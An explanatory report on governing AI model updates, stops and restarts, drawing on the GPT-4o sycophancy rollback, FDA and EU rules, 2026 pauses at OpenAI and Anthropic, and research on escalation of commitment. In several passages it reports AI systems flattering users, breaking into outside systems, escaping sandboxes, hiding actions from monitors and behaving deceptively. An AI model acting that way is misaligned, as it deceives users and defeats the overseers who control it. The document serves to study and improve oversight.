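In April 2025 OpenAI approved what it expected to be a fairly subtle update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model as endorsing harmful ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

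OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One rewarded the model during reinforcement learning for the kinds of responses users had given a thumbs up. Each change had looked good when the team tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

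The combined model then went through the usual review.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. Nobody explicitly named sycophancy |
| Test for sycophancy | The review had none |

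OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update because of a few testers' impressions. The company launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was almost bound to miss the fault because it measured success partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs up. Flattering people more would probably have raised the model's score. The expert testers were looking for something other than approval, so their doubts should have counted for more. Holding the release for a few days would have given them time to work out what felt wrong and write a test for it.

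OpenAI's Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company's researchers were studying related problems. But the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests of deception and false statements more to track progress than to block launches.

OpenAI handled the withdrawal much better than the review. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick, partial fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted roughly five days.

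OpenAI then changed its approval process. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the user trial looks good. It was also adding a test for sycophancy and planned to try some updates early with volunteers. It said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

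In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised better training and more tests but didn't mention the testers' doubts, so readers couldn't tell that the decision to launch was part of the problem. Both posts are the company's own account, though in the second it admits a mistake that outsiders would have struggled to discover.

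The second post concludes that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". This is right as a warning about complacency, but it would soon fail as a rule for reviews, because reviewers who must study every update closely will start to skim.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorize many medical devices before anyone can sell them, and a significant change normally needs a new application. For AI software, that could mean a new application each time the manufacturer retrains it. To avoid this, the agency lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, and approves the planned changes along with the current version.

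The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The list should be short, and each change must be testable.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and install the update. It sets the pass mark in advance.
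- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what they do in total.

The FDA's 2025 edition keeps these parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the edition includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while still detecting nearly as many real emergencies as the original. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a drop of two percentage points.

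After retraining, false alarms fall from 20% to 12%. The software detects 89% of emergencies, and the statistical test rules out a detection rate below 88%. The manufacturer followed the protocol, so it can install the update, tell users and file the results without asking the FDA again. If the software had missed the pass mark because of the retraining, the manufacturer would have had to record the failure and leave the old version in place.

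In another version of the example, the retrained software is no better at its original task but can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan contains no such claim and no method for testing it, so the manufacturer needs a new application. It would also need one if it made a planned change but didn't test it as planned. In the guidance's example, a manufacturer of ventilator software had to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

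The guidance isn't binding, but it is based on a law that manufacturers must follow. A manufacturer that departs from its approved plan may be selling the device illegally, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction.

The method would need changing for a general AI model. In the early-warning example, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA because it wants to make a new claim. But a language model that unexpectedly learns to break into computers is equally dangerous whether or not its developer advertises the skill. The developer's plan would therefore need tests for abilities that nobody was trying to add. It could also cover fewer kinds of change than the plan for a patient monitor, because a general model doesn't have a single narrow purpose.

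### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act has a similar test for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A *substantial modification* is a change to a system already on the market that its provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. It must also affect the system's compliance with the Act or change the system's assessed purpose. The modified version counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. If another company makes the change, that company takes on the provider's duties.

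As with an FDA plan, changes the provider set out beforehand don't require a new assessment, at least for systems that keep learning after sale. However, the FDA approves the plan, while under the Act many providers assess their own systems. CERRE points out that a provider can choose how broadly to define its original assessment. A provider that describes its future changes vaguely enough might seldom need a new one.

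CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would be one if the retailer only retrained the software on last year's applications, or lowered the score needed for the shortlist. Lowering the score could change who gets an interview, even though it changes no code.

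The paper recommends guidance that covers changes to the model, the tools and instructions around it, its safeguards, and the people who supervise it. This is a good checklist for any developer, since a log of model versions would record only changes to the model. The paper also argues that routine updates should be exempt. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, would benefit from this exemption, but requiring a review for every update would also discourage repairs.

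General-purpose systems fit the Act badly because they have no original assessment for a fixed purpose to compare a change with. A company that builds a tool for ranking CVs on top of a chat model becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the model has not changed. It is unclear whether the same applies when personnel staff ask their office AI assistant to compare two candidates. An AI agent might also start screening applicants as part of a larger task, without anyone having decided to use it for that.

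The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will start to apply on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). High-risk systems already on the market by those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Some companies may therefore put off a redesign that would make an old system safer.

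### A rule for sorting changes

An AI developer could combine the FDA's list of approved changes with the EU's attention to purpose, and give testers' doubts more weight than they received in April 2025.

| Route | Which changes | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Changes on an approved list, tested by the listed method, with every result inside its margin. Examples are faster servers or retraining on newer data of the same kind | Nobody, if the tests pass. The log records the results |
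| Short review of one to three days | Changes that are not on the list but keep the same tools, permissions, safeguards and users. Examples are a new reward signal, or several changes combined for the first time | A reviewer from outside the team |
| Full review | New tools or permissions, longer unsupervised work, weaker safeguards, a new purpose or group of users, a score above a warning level, or publication of the weights | The people who approved the release |

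A change should move up one level of review if a test fails, if a tester has a doubt that nobody can explain, or if the team can't tell which level the change belongs in. The GPT-4o update would have started with a short review because of its new reward signal, then moved to a full one because the testers were uneasy. The reviewers might still have approved it, but they would have had to explain in writing why they gave the user trial more weight than the testers' concerns.

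Urgent repairs should be exempt from review before release. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions late on a Sunday night, waiting three days for a reviewer would have been unreasonable. A team should be able to tighten a safeguard or restore an approved version immediately and have the change reviewed within a few days. It should not be able to use this exemption to add anything.

Teams will learn which descriptions of a change get it approved fastest. Reviewers can guard against this by checking a random sample of the changes that passed on automated tests alone. At a company that makes 400 such changes a month, checking one in twenty means 20 checks, which one person could probably manage.

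### Small changes that add up

Even if the team sorts every change correctly, a series of small ones can take a model past a threshold. Suppose the rules allow each update to the intensive-care software to lower the share of emergencies it detects by up to two percentage points from the previous version. Five updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass, and detection would fall from 90% to 82.5%. If the manufacturer compares every version with the original, the second update fails, because 87% is below the limit of 88%. The FDA recommends testing against both the original and the latest version for this reason.

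AI developers need the same fixed baseline for dangerous skills, and they need larger tests. A 50-exercise hacking test is too noisy to detect a three-point rise, and even a 400-exercise test wouldn't detect it reliably. Four updates that each added three points would raise the score by 12, which the larger test would detect, but only if testers compared the model with the last fully reviewed version.

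Changes can also interact, as they seem to have done in GPT-4o. Ten changes can combine in 1,013 ways, so a team can't test every combination, but it can test the exact version that users will get. OpenAI did this, which helped little because none of its tests measured the fault. Keeping each change easy to remove would at least shorten the search for a cause.

The effects may even appear in another company's product. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second, from a different vendor, uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be after surgery. The first vendor improves its estimates with an update that its plan covers. The estimates now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may work less well although nobody has changed them. Whoever approves the second program should list what it depends on, and the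 first vendor should warn its customers before the update.

As a backstop, CERRE suggests that the EU consider periodic checks on whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it worries about the extra work. The FDA's system is weaker here because, although a manufacturer that files a new application must summarize the changes made under its plan, the agency doesn't intend to reassess whether each was adequate. A frontier developer could require a full review every six months, after ten short reviews, or when the total change in any important score exceeds its margin, whichever comes first.

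### When the weights are public

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update in about a day because it ran the model on its own computers. If it had published the weights, it couldn't have recalled them, and a corrected version would have helped only the people who chose to install it. A government order to withdraw the model would have met the same problem.

Anyone with the weights can also make the changes that a developer would send to a full review, such as removing safeguards or connecting any tool they like. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities.

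Reviewers therefore have to judge the model that a capable outsider could make from the weights. In August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI used further training to make the larger one as good as it could at biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, an existing OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. This was useful evidence about the methods of 2025, from a team with more skill and computing power than most attackers. It can't cover methods invented later, and an approval to publish weights can't usefully expire.

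Publishing a model's weights therefore requires a wider safety margin than hosting the model on the developer's own computers. The invented model that scored 30% on hacking exercises at release, and later 46%, could reasonably pass a review for hosted access, since the developer can add safeguards when the score rises. Reviewers who expected a rise of that size should refuse to approve publication of its weights. They could let the developer host the model for several months first, then decide on publication after seeing what users manage to do with it.

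Public weights do have the advantage of letting users avoid unreviewed updates. A hospital that runs its own copy can test one version thoroughly and keep it for years, and the developer can't change it. That is a good reason to publish models that remain far below every threshold even after determined retraining.

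## Carry out a stop, a redirection and a restart

An AI company may have hundreds of jobs running on one model when a review or an alert leads to a decision to stop. Staff then have to work out which computers the decision applies to, choose which jobs to halt, save what investigators will need, tell the people affected, and write down the conditions for restarting.

### What halts and what continues

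After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused all runs of its frontier models on research clusters that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a narrower and safer way to execute code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. By 18 August some research had restarted under the new controls, but a significant number of jobs involving the Astra model were still waiting.

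The right order is to halt a whole class of work and then readmit jobs one at a time. A list of only the dangerous jobs will leave out the ones nobody remembers, and OpenAI needed ten days to find the last copy of its research model's family. If staff instead cut off something every job in the class needs, such as a network connection or access to the weights, forgotten jobs stop too, and their owners soon ask about them.

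Safety research should mostly continue during a stop, because it often produces the fix. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment jobs to the new, more secure environments first. But it is better to judge each job by what it can reach than by whether it is called safety work. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking skills, which most people would call safety work. A team studying a saved copy of the model on machines with no network can carry on the same afternoon, but a team that needs the model to have tools and a live connection has to wait.

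Products built on earlier models can usually stay on sale, unless they share the fault. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* said that the August measures were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". According to SmarterX, a company that publishes research on AI in business, Sam Altman added on X that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause affected "further-out releases". Stating the scope this precisely also keeps outsiders from assuming that a company has stopped more than it has.

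### Saving the run and telling people

If the team saves a checkpoint every three hours, a halt loses at most three hours of training. Along with the weights, each checkpoint has to include the run's place in the training data, the exact version of the code and tasks, and the running averages that guide the next adjustment to the weights. Without these, the restarted run may behave differently from the old one, and the team won't know whether the repair caused the difference.

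Investigators need the model's outputs and written reasoning, the network records, and a list of the passwords its agents held. Staff should copy all this to storage that neither the agents nor the training team can alter. The person on duty should record the passwords and then cancel them at once, even though this changes the system under investigation. Staff should also guard the saved weights, because a thief could still take and run a frozen model.

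The company then has to tell the staff whose work has stopped, the safety officer, the board committee, any outside evaluators, and everyone whose systems the model touched. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized after models gained unintended access to Australian government websites and acknowledged that OpenAI had not responded properly. A first notice needs only a date, the addresses involved and a person to call. Another organization can use those to start searching its own logs before it has a full explanation.

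### Seven stops compared

The table covers seven safety-related stops and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic between August and November 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the date the company's largest run restarted, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes that company's pause of some RL environments.

| Stop | Trigger | Person or body that decided | Scope | Duration | Restart condition | Outside verification |
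|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL pause, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking skills | Unknown | RL on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run, on hold by 18 August | Same as above | Unknown | One run | Start unknown, ended 28 August | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards, with no pass mark | Unknown |
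| Anthropic's RL environments, announced 31 August | Unknown | Unknown | Higher-risk environments | Several weeks | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's September pause, from 20 September | A research model reached the internet | Unknown | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and their internal use | 11 days | Confidence in "additional safeguards" | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved 28 September | Poor results in internal tests | Unknown | The release planned for October | Unknown, no new date | Unknown | Unknown |
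| Anthropic's hold on general release, announced 30 November | Safeguards against misuse not strong enough | Unknown | New frontier models, possibly only some of them | Start unknown, still in force on 30 November | Better detection and prevention of misuse, pass mark unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run, announced 30 November | No incident, but a higher standard | Unknown | One run | At least six weeks, from November to January | The company is satisfied with its safety and security progress | Unknown |

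The third column matters most for judging who has the authority to stop a project. Both companies used "we" when announcing these decisions, so it's unclear who made them. OpenAI's board committee may have used its power to hold a release, or Altman may have decided and the committee agreed. A chief executive's decision to halt a project doesn't show that anyone else could have halted it.

The companies' general promises have the same weakness. In September OpenAI promised to slow or stop development whenever "we find that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk", so OpenAI itself would have to make that finding. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* that the companies are "kind of improvising as they go". She thinks that each weighs the evidence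 a little differently because there is no settled science of safe AI development, and that auditors invited in by a company are partly at its mercy and need legal protection.

### How the September pause ended

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the triggering incident to 2 September, but other accounts give 20 September, which fits the 11-day pause.

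Scripps News reported that when the pause began, OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That is a poor restart condition because a manager could meet it by adding one safeguard and being confident that it was in place.

OpenAI did more than its condition required. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI then patched the software, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

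OpenAI also took frontier training off the internet, and models now practise browsing on a stored copy of the web. The company blamed a configuration error for the events of 20 September but never established the exact route that the research model took, so nobody could be sure that the route had been closed. Removing the connection was therefore a sensible precaution.

OpenAI concluded that agents had no easy way to get online without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune. This left open the possibility of a difficult route, or an easy one that a monitor would notice, so the restart depended heavily on the monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that, in a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards,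 but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, when training had already been running for three weeks.

The exercise also turned up a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version. A fix in the source code doesn't protect machines that are still running an older version, so reviewers at a restart should check which version of the software each machine is running.

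The September escape also casts doubt on the August restart. OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its research environments, but a model got onto the internet again 23 days after the company restarted its largest run. Nobody outside the company knows whether that model came from the same run. Even so, when a fault returns after a restart, reviewers should reopen the earlier decision and find out which condition was too weak.

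### GPT-6.1 Astra as a redirection

OpenAI had planned to build GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The company's testers found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that the model had become more persistent and less likely to avoid tasks. The improvement and the fault may well have had the same cause, since a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks and also get around more limits.

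Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, called the decision a cancellation, while Scripps News called it a delay. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training, which makes the decision a redirection in gate-review terms. If OpenAI had called it a redirection and said what the next version must achieve, there would have been less room for disagreement.

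Redirection suits this kind of fault because the testers complained about behaviour that later training can change. The team can go back to an earlier checkpoint, change what it rewards and train again, which costs much less than repeating pretraining.

The team may train the model just to pass the tests it failed. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 8% of the reviewers' 400 tests. The reviewers share 200 of the tests with the team and withhold the rest. After retraining, the model breaks its instructions in 1% of the shared tests but 6% of the withheld ones. It has mostly learned the shared tests, so the reviewers should send it back again. They should be especially strict about deception, because a retrained model may have learned to hide it.

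The case is mildly encouraging evidence about stop authority, because researchers raised concerns and OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before its developer conference. But the loss was smaller than it looks, since GPT-6 Astra had come out only a few weeks earlier and the company still had a new flagship to sell. The White House was also about to host AI executives, so caution may have been good publicity that week. Above all, management agreed with the people who had doubts, so the case doesn't show whether they could have blocked the launch if Altman had insisted on it.

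It also covers only release. Three days after shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI resumed internal use of its frontier models, and it is unclear whether GPT-6.1 was one of them. If staff could use it with company passwords, its tendency to go beyond its instructions still mattered.

### Anthropic's planned hold

According to Global News, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The delay did not result from a failed test either.

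A planned hold is much easier to carry out than an emergency stop because there is no evidence to preserve or victim to notify, and the chips can be used for other work. Anthropic has also made good use of its hold. It had already moved dozens of people from its RL, pretraining and inference teams to safety and security projects, and Mathur reports that it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. They are working on restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and on replacing outside software with the company's own. Some of the people who would have worked on the new model are therefore doing work that must be done before training can begin, whereas the SPICE team could do little during its hold except wait for stakeholders.

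Anthropic faced no emergency, so it also had time to write a precise restart condition. The published one is vague because the company only has to be satisfied with its own progress by January. It could have required, for example, that all its frontier model weights be inside the restricted clusters and that no severe security issue be more than 14 days old. It could also have reversed the default, so that pretraining stays off until a named person or body approves it.

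The delay shows that a chief executive can hold back his company's next big project 11 days after its stock-market debut, but not what would happen if Amodei wanted to start in January and the Responsible Scaling Officer did not. Amodei considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI can be built safely, "we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei would notice that he was wrong, or why he would then stop. Amodei could answer much of this objection by publishing a list of findings that would change his mind.

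The scope of Anthropic's hold on general release is unclear. Scripps News reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that some frontier models must wait until the company is better at detecting and preventing misuse, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also reports that some launches are postponed. Scripps News adds that Anthropic has kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. These reports are compatible if the hold is recent, if it covers only some models, or if updates don't count as new models, in which case its scope depends on what Anthropic chooses to call an update.

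### What a stop costs

Amodei writes of "costly delays". Altman and Brockman say in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had a real competitive cost, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The press accounts of both essays give no amounts, so the figures below are invented.

Idle computing power is the most obvious cost of stopping a run. If a run uses 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, two idle weeks cost $84 million. If the company can use 70% of the chips for safety tests, smaller experiments or serving customers, it wastes only about $25 million. A company that plans a hold can find other uses for its chips more easily than one that has to stop a run overnight.

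Lost revenue can cost more. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $50 million a week until a competitor matches it, which will happen in 12 weeks whatever the company does. A six-week delay permanently loses $300 million, half the total. If the competitor also waits six weeks, most of that money is delayed rather than lost. This explains why Altman and Brockman object that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They want shared standards, but their essay doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

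Investors may be more tolerant of delays than executives expect. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. This is weak evidence, because it is one day's price for a newly listed company whose shares were already volatile, but the announcement clearly didn't cause a collapse.

The safeguards that make a restart possible may take more resources than the stop. A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, and it runs all year. These percentages apply to different kinds of work, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, a company that budgets only for the pause will be tempted to cut the monitoring afterwards. Altman seemed to accept this in September. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote that safety cases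 and monitoring have real costs and that pacing is worth them. He also wrote that by "pacing" he did not mean "stopping".

Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and Amodei expects it to make up part of the six weeks, though far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. If small experiments lead to a better method that takes two weeks off the later run, the real delay is four weeks. That helps the company, but the January run will then differ from the one planned for November and may produce a more capable model. The team therefore needs to revise its forecasts, and reviewers should assess the new plan.

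A stop at one company protects the public only until others catch up. Paul Roetzer, the founder of SmarterX, expects open models to match the most powerful private ones within six to 12 months. The company should therefore use the time for work that will still be useful after others catch up, such as warning software makers about flaws that a strong model can exploit.

### A sample restart decision

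In this invented case, staff froze an RL run on 2 March after agents reached the internet. The training team retrained a copy of the model from the 24 February checkpoint, using new rewards and isolated machines. The team then asked to restart the full run, and reviewers met on 16 March.

| Part of the decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Restart the full run, with 20,000 jobs a day |
| Cause | Agents used a wrongly configured server to reach the internet |
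| Still unexplained | One of the 14 outside connections |
| Repair | Staff removed the server and cut the cluster off from the internet. A second team checked every machine |
| Escape test | An outside team made 3,000 attempts, and none succeeded |
| Monitor test | The monitor flagged 97 of 100 planted breaches within 30 minutes |
| Behaviour | The retrained model tries to leave its sandbox in 9 of every 10,000 jobs, down from 40. The limit is 5 |
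| Decision | Redirect. The team must change the training again, but may run a trial of 200 jobs a day for seven days to gather evidence |
| Halt again if | A job contacts any outside address, or the monitor stops receiving logs |
| Next review | 24 March. The run stays off unless reviewers approve it |
| Decided by | The safety officer. The head of training objected in writing |

The retrained model missed the limit on attempted escapes, so the full run could not restart. The head of training argued that every attempt had failed and that the escape test was perfect. But 3,000 attempts without an escape can't rule out a success rate of about one in 1,000. The full run would produce about 18 attempts a day, so at that success rate an agent would escape roughly every eight weeks. A monitor that misses 3% of attempts would overlook one about every two days. The week-long trial would produce only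 one or two attempts, with about a 4% chance that the monitor missed any.

The reviewers allowed the trial despite the unexplained connection because staff had removed the faulty server and also cut the cluster off from the internet, which should block the unknown route too. If staff had only removed the server, the connection would have been a good reason to refuse even the trial. The reviewers asked investigators to keep looking for the route until 24 March, and asked the outside team to attempt escapes from inside the trial while it ran.

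## Test whether the reviews can still stop anything

The reviewers in that invented case refused a restart that the head of training wanted. Real reviewers may find this much harder. A company can lose the ability to refuse without changing any of its rules: the meetings still happen and the team still presents its evidence, but everyone has come to expect approval.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
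| Managers are attached to the project | Results get worse, but nobody changes the forecast | Bring in reviewers who did not approve the earlier stage |
| The company's plans assume approval | A release date or revenue figure appears in a plan before the review | Leave unapproved models out of forecasts and announcements |
| The burden of proof moves | Reviewers ask an objector to prove that there is a danger | Hold the project unless the team can show that it is safe |
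| Competitors are close behind | Reviewers discuss a rival's launch | Agree on conditions that stop several companies together |
| The company rewrites its rules | A criterion gets looser shortly before a project would fail it | Apply looser wording only from the next model |

### Gates that never stop anything

Robert Cooper, who developed Stage-Gate, has long complained that many firms' gates don't stop projects. He compares the projects to express trains that slow down at stations but don't stop until the end of the line. In surveys by Cooper and his colleagues, in which managers rated their own firms, only about a third of firms had tough gates throughout the process. Cooper also describes how the problem arises. One maker of communications equipment added a product's expected sales to its financial plan as soon as the idea passed the first gate. Cancelling the product later would have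 left the plan short of revenue, so reviewers at the remaining gates could only approve it. An AI company creates the same problem if it promises investors revenue from a model that reviewers haven't seen.

Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, found three reasons projects kept going at Sony Ericsson, a former maker of mobile phones. Early in a project, nobody knew enough to show that its business case was wrong. Later the evidence was easier to get, but staff were concentrating on finishing the product and didn't update the case. When somebody did revise a case downwards, the attention this drew seemed to make cancellation less likely. This is one company's history, but a bad safety result at an AI developer may likewise bring in senior people who then work hard to get the model through review.

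### Why managers keep failing products

Researchers use the term *escalation of commitment* for persisting with a course of action after the evidence has turned against it. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) studied it in controlled experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to keep a new product after a bad launch, when dropping it made more financial sense.

*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) found that even in the control condition, 14 of 41 executives, about a third, kept the product. In the other conditions, between 45% and 100% kept it. All twenty academic experts who received the financial information for the same decision dropped it.

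The 1997 article, *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, also tested five decision aids.

| What the researchers tried | Did managers persist less? |
|---|---|
| Giving managers better information | Not much |
| Having managers commit at launch to a stopping rule they wrote themselves | Not much |
| Having managers commit at launch to a stopping rule set for them | Yes |
| Bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop | Yes, by slightly more |

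None of these brought persistence down to the level of the control condition. Better information had only a weak effect, so giving more test results to reviewers who are reluctant to stop a project may do little. Of the two kinds of stopping rule, the kind that people set for themselves failed, and an AI training team that writes its own criteria is using that kind.

The 2006 experiment helps explain why bringing in a new decision-maker works. Its 142 participants, business students and middle managers, read about a company that could spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved truck valve. In the scenario, some made the launch decision themselves, with a promotion at stake. The others gave anonymous opinions while their boss decided, then spent two years on a different project. Both groups later learned that the valve had won much less market share than expected because of a production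 problem that nobody could fix. Selling the machinery would bring in more than continuing.

The researchers set aside 12 participants who had opposed the launch or whose forecasts implied they would have. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52%) chose to continue. After accounting for participants' beliefs about the product, the researchers found no statistically significant effect of having made the first decision. Early optimism mattered most, and it led people to read the bad news too favourably. A new reviewer may therefore be little better than the old one if she has spent months hearing how good the model will be. She should see the new test results before she reads the team's case for continuing.

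Even a stopping rule set by somebody else can backfire. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 business students a version of the same case. Half learned that the valve's market share had to be at least 25%. After two years it was 23.75%, so the product had failed. Students given the rule rated its performance less bad than the other students did (4.17 against 5.03 on a nine-point scale) and were more likely to continue. They seem to have treated 25% as a target they had nearly reached. The rule had the same effect on participants who had not launched the product.

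The main flaw in the experiment's rule was probably that it left the decision open after the product missed its limit. In that case, a gate should put the project on hold automatically, and anyone who wants to continue should have to request an exception in writing. AI companies will also get results close to their limits, such as the 1.97 that METR calculated for Anthropic's speedup against a threshold of two.

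### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and they were slow to close a gap when cold. On the coldest earlier launch, with the joints at about 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past a seal. The engineers expected about 29°F (−2°C) in the morning and wanted to wait for at least 53°F.

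NASA's booster managers criticized Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. One said he was appalled, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to talk among themselves, and the most senior one told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

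Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that a contractor normally had to show it was safe to fly. That night, he said, "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. Nobody could prove this, because no shuttle had ever flown in such cold. Under the normal rule, the lack of evidence would have kept Challenger on the ground, but because the burden of proof was reversed, the launch went ahead.

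The engineers also had a stronger case than they presented. Their evidence on temperature covered only flights with damaged seals, including one in warm weather, so cold didn't seem to make much difference. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that all four launches below 66°F had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. A reviewer who had asked for data on every flight could have seen this before the launch.

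Well before that evening, in 1985, NASA had formally restricted launches because of damage to the seals, and managers then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Challenger flew without any record of a waiver. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had accepted a little more damage at each review until it seemed normal, without knowingly breaking the rules. Her account suggests that the reversal of the burden of proof resulted more from many easy approvals than from one bad meeting.

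The commission found that the officials who gave the final approval never learned of the engineers' objection. At an AI company, the person who approves a model should receive every objection in the objector's own words. If someone at the review asks an engineer to prove that a model is dangerous, the chair should instead ask the team to prove that it is safe.

### Anthropic's changed pause pledge

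Competition can weaken a review even when everyone agrees on the evidence. METR's comparison of company frameworks quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was in force in 2025. Under that version, if a model in pretraining matched or exceeded one that needed stronger security, Anthropic promised to pause training until that security was in place and sufficient. If temporary measures could not protect the existing model's weights, Anthropic would delete them. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

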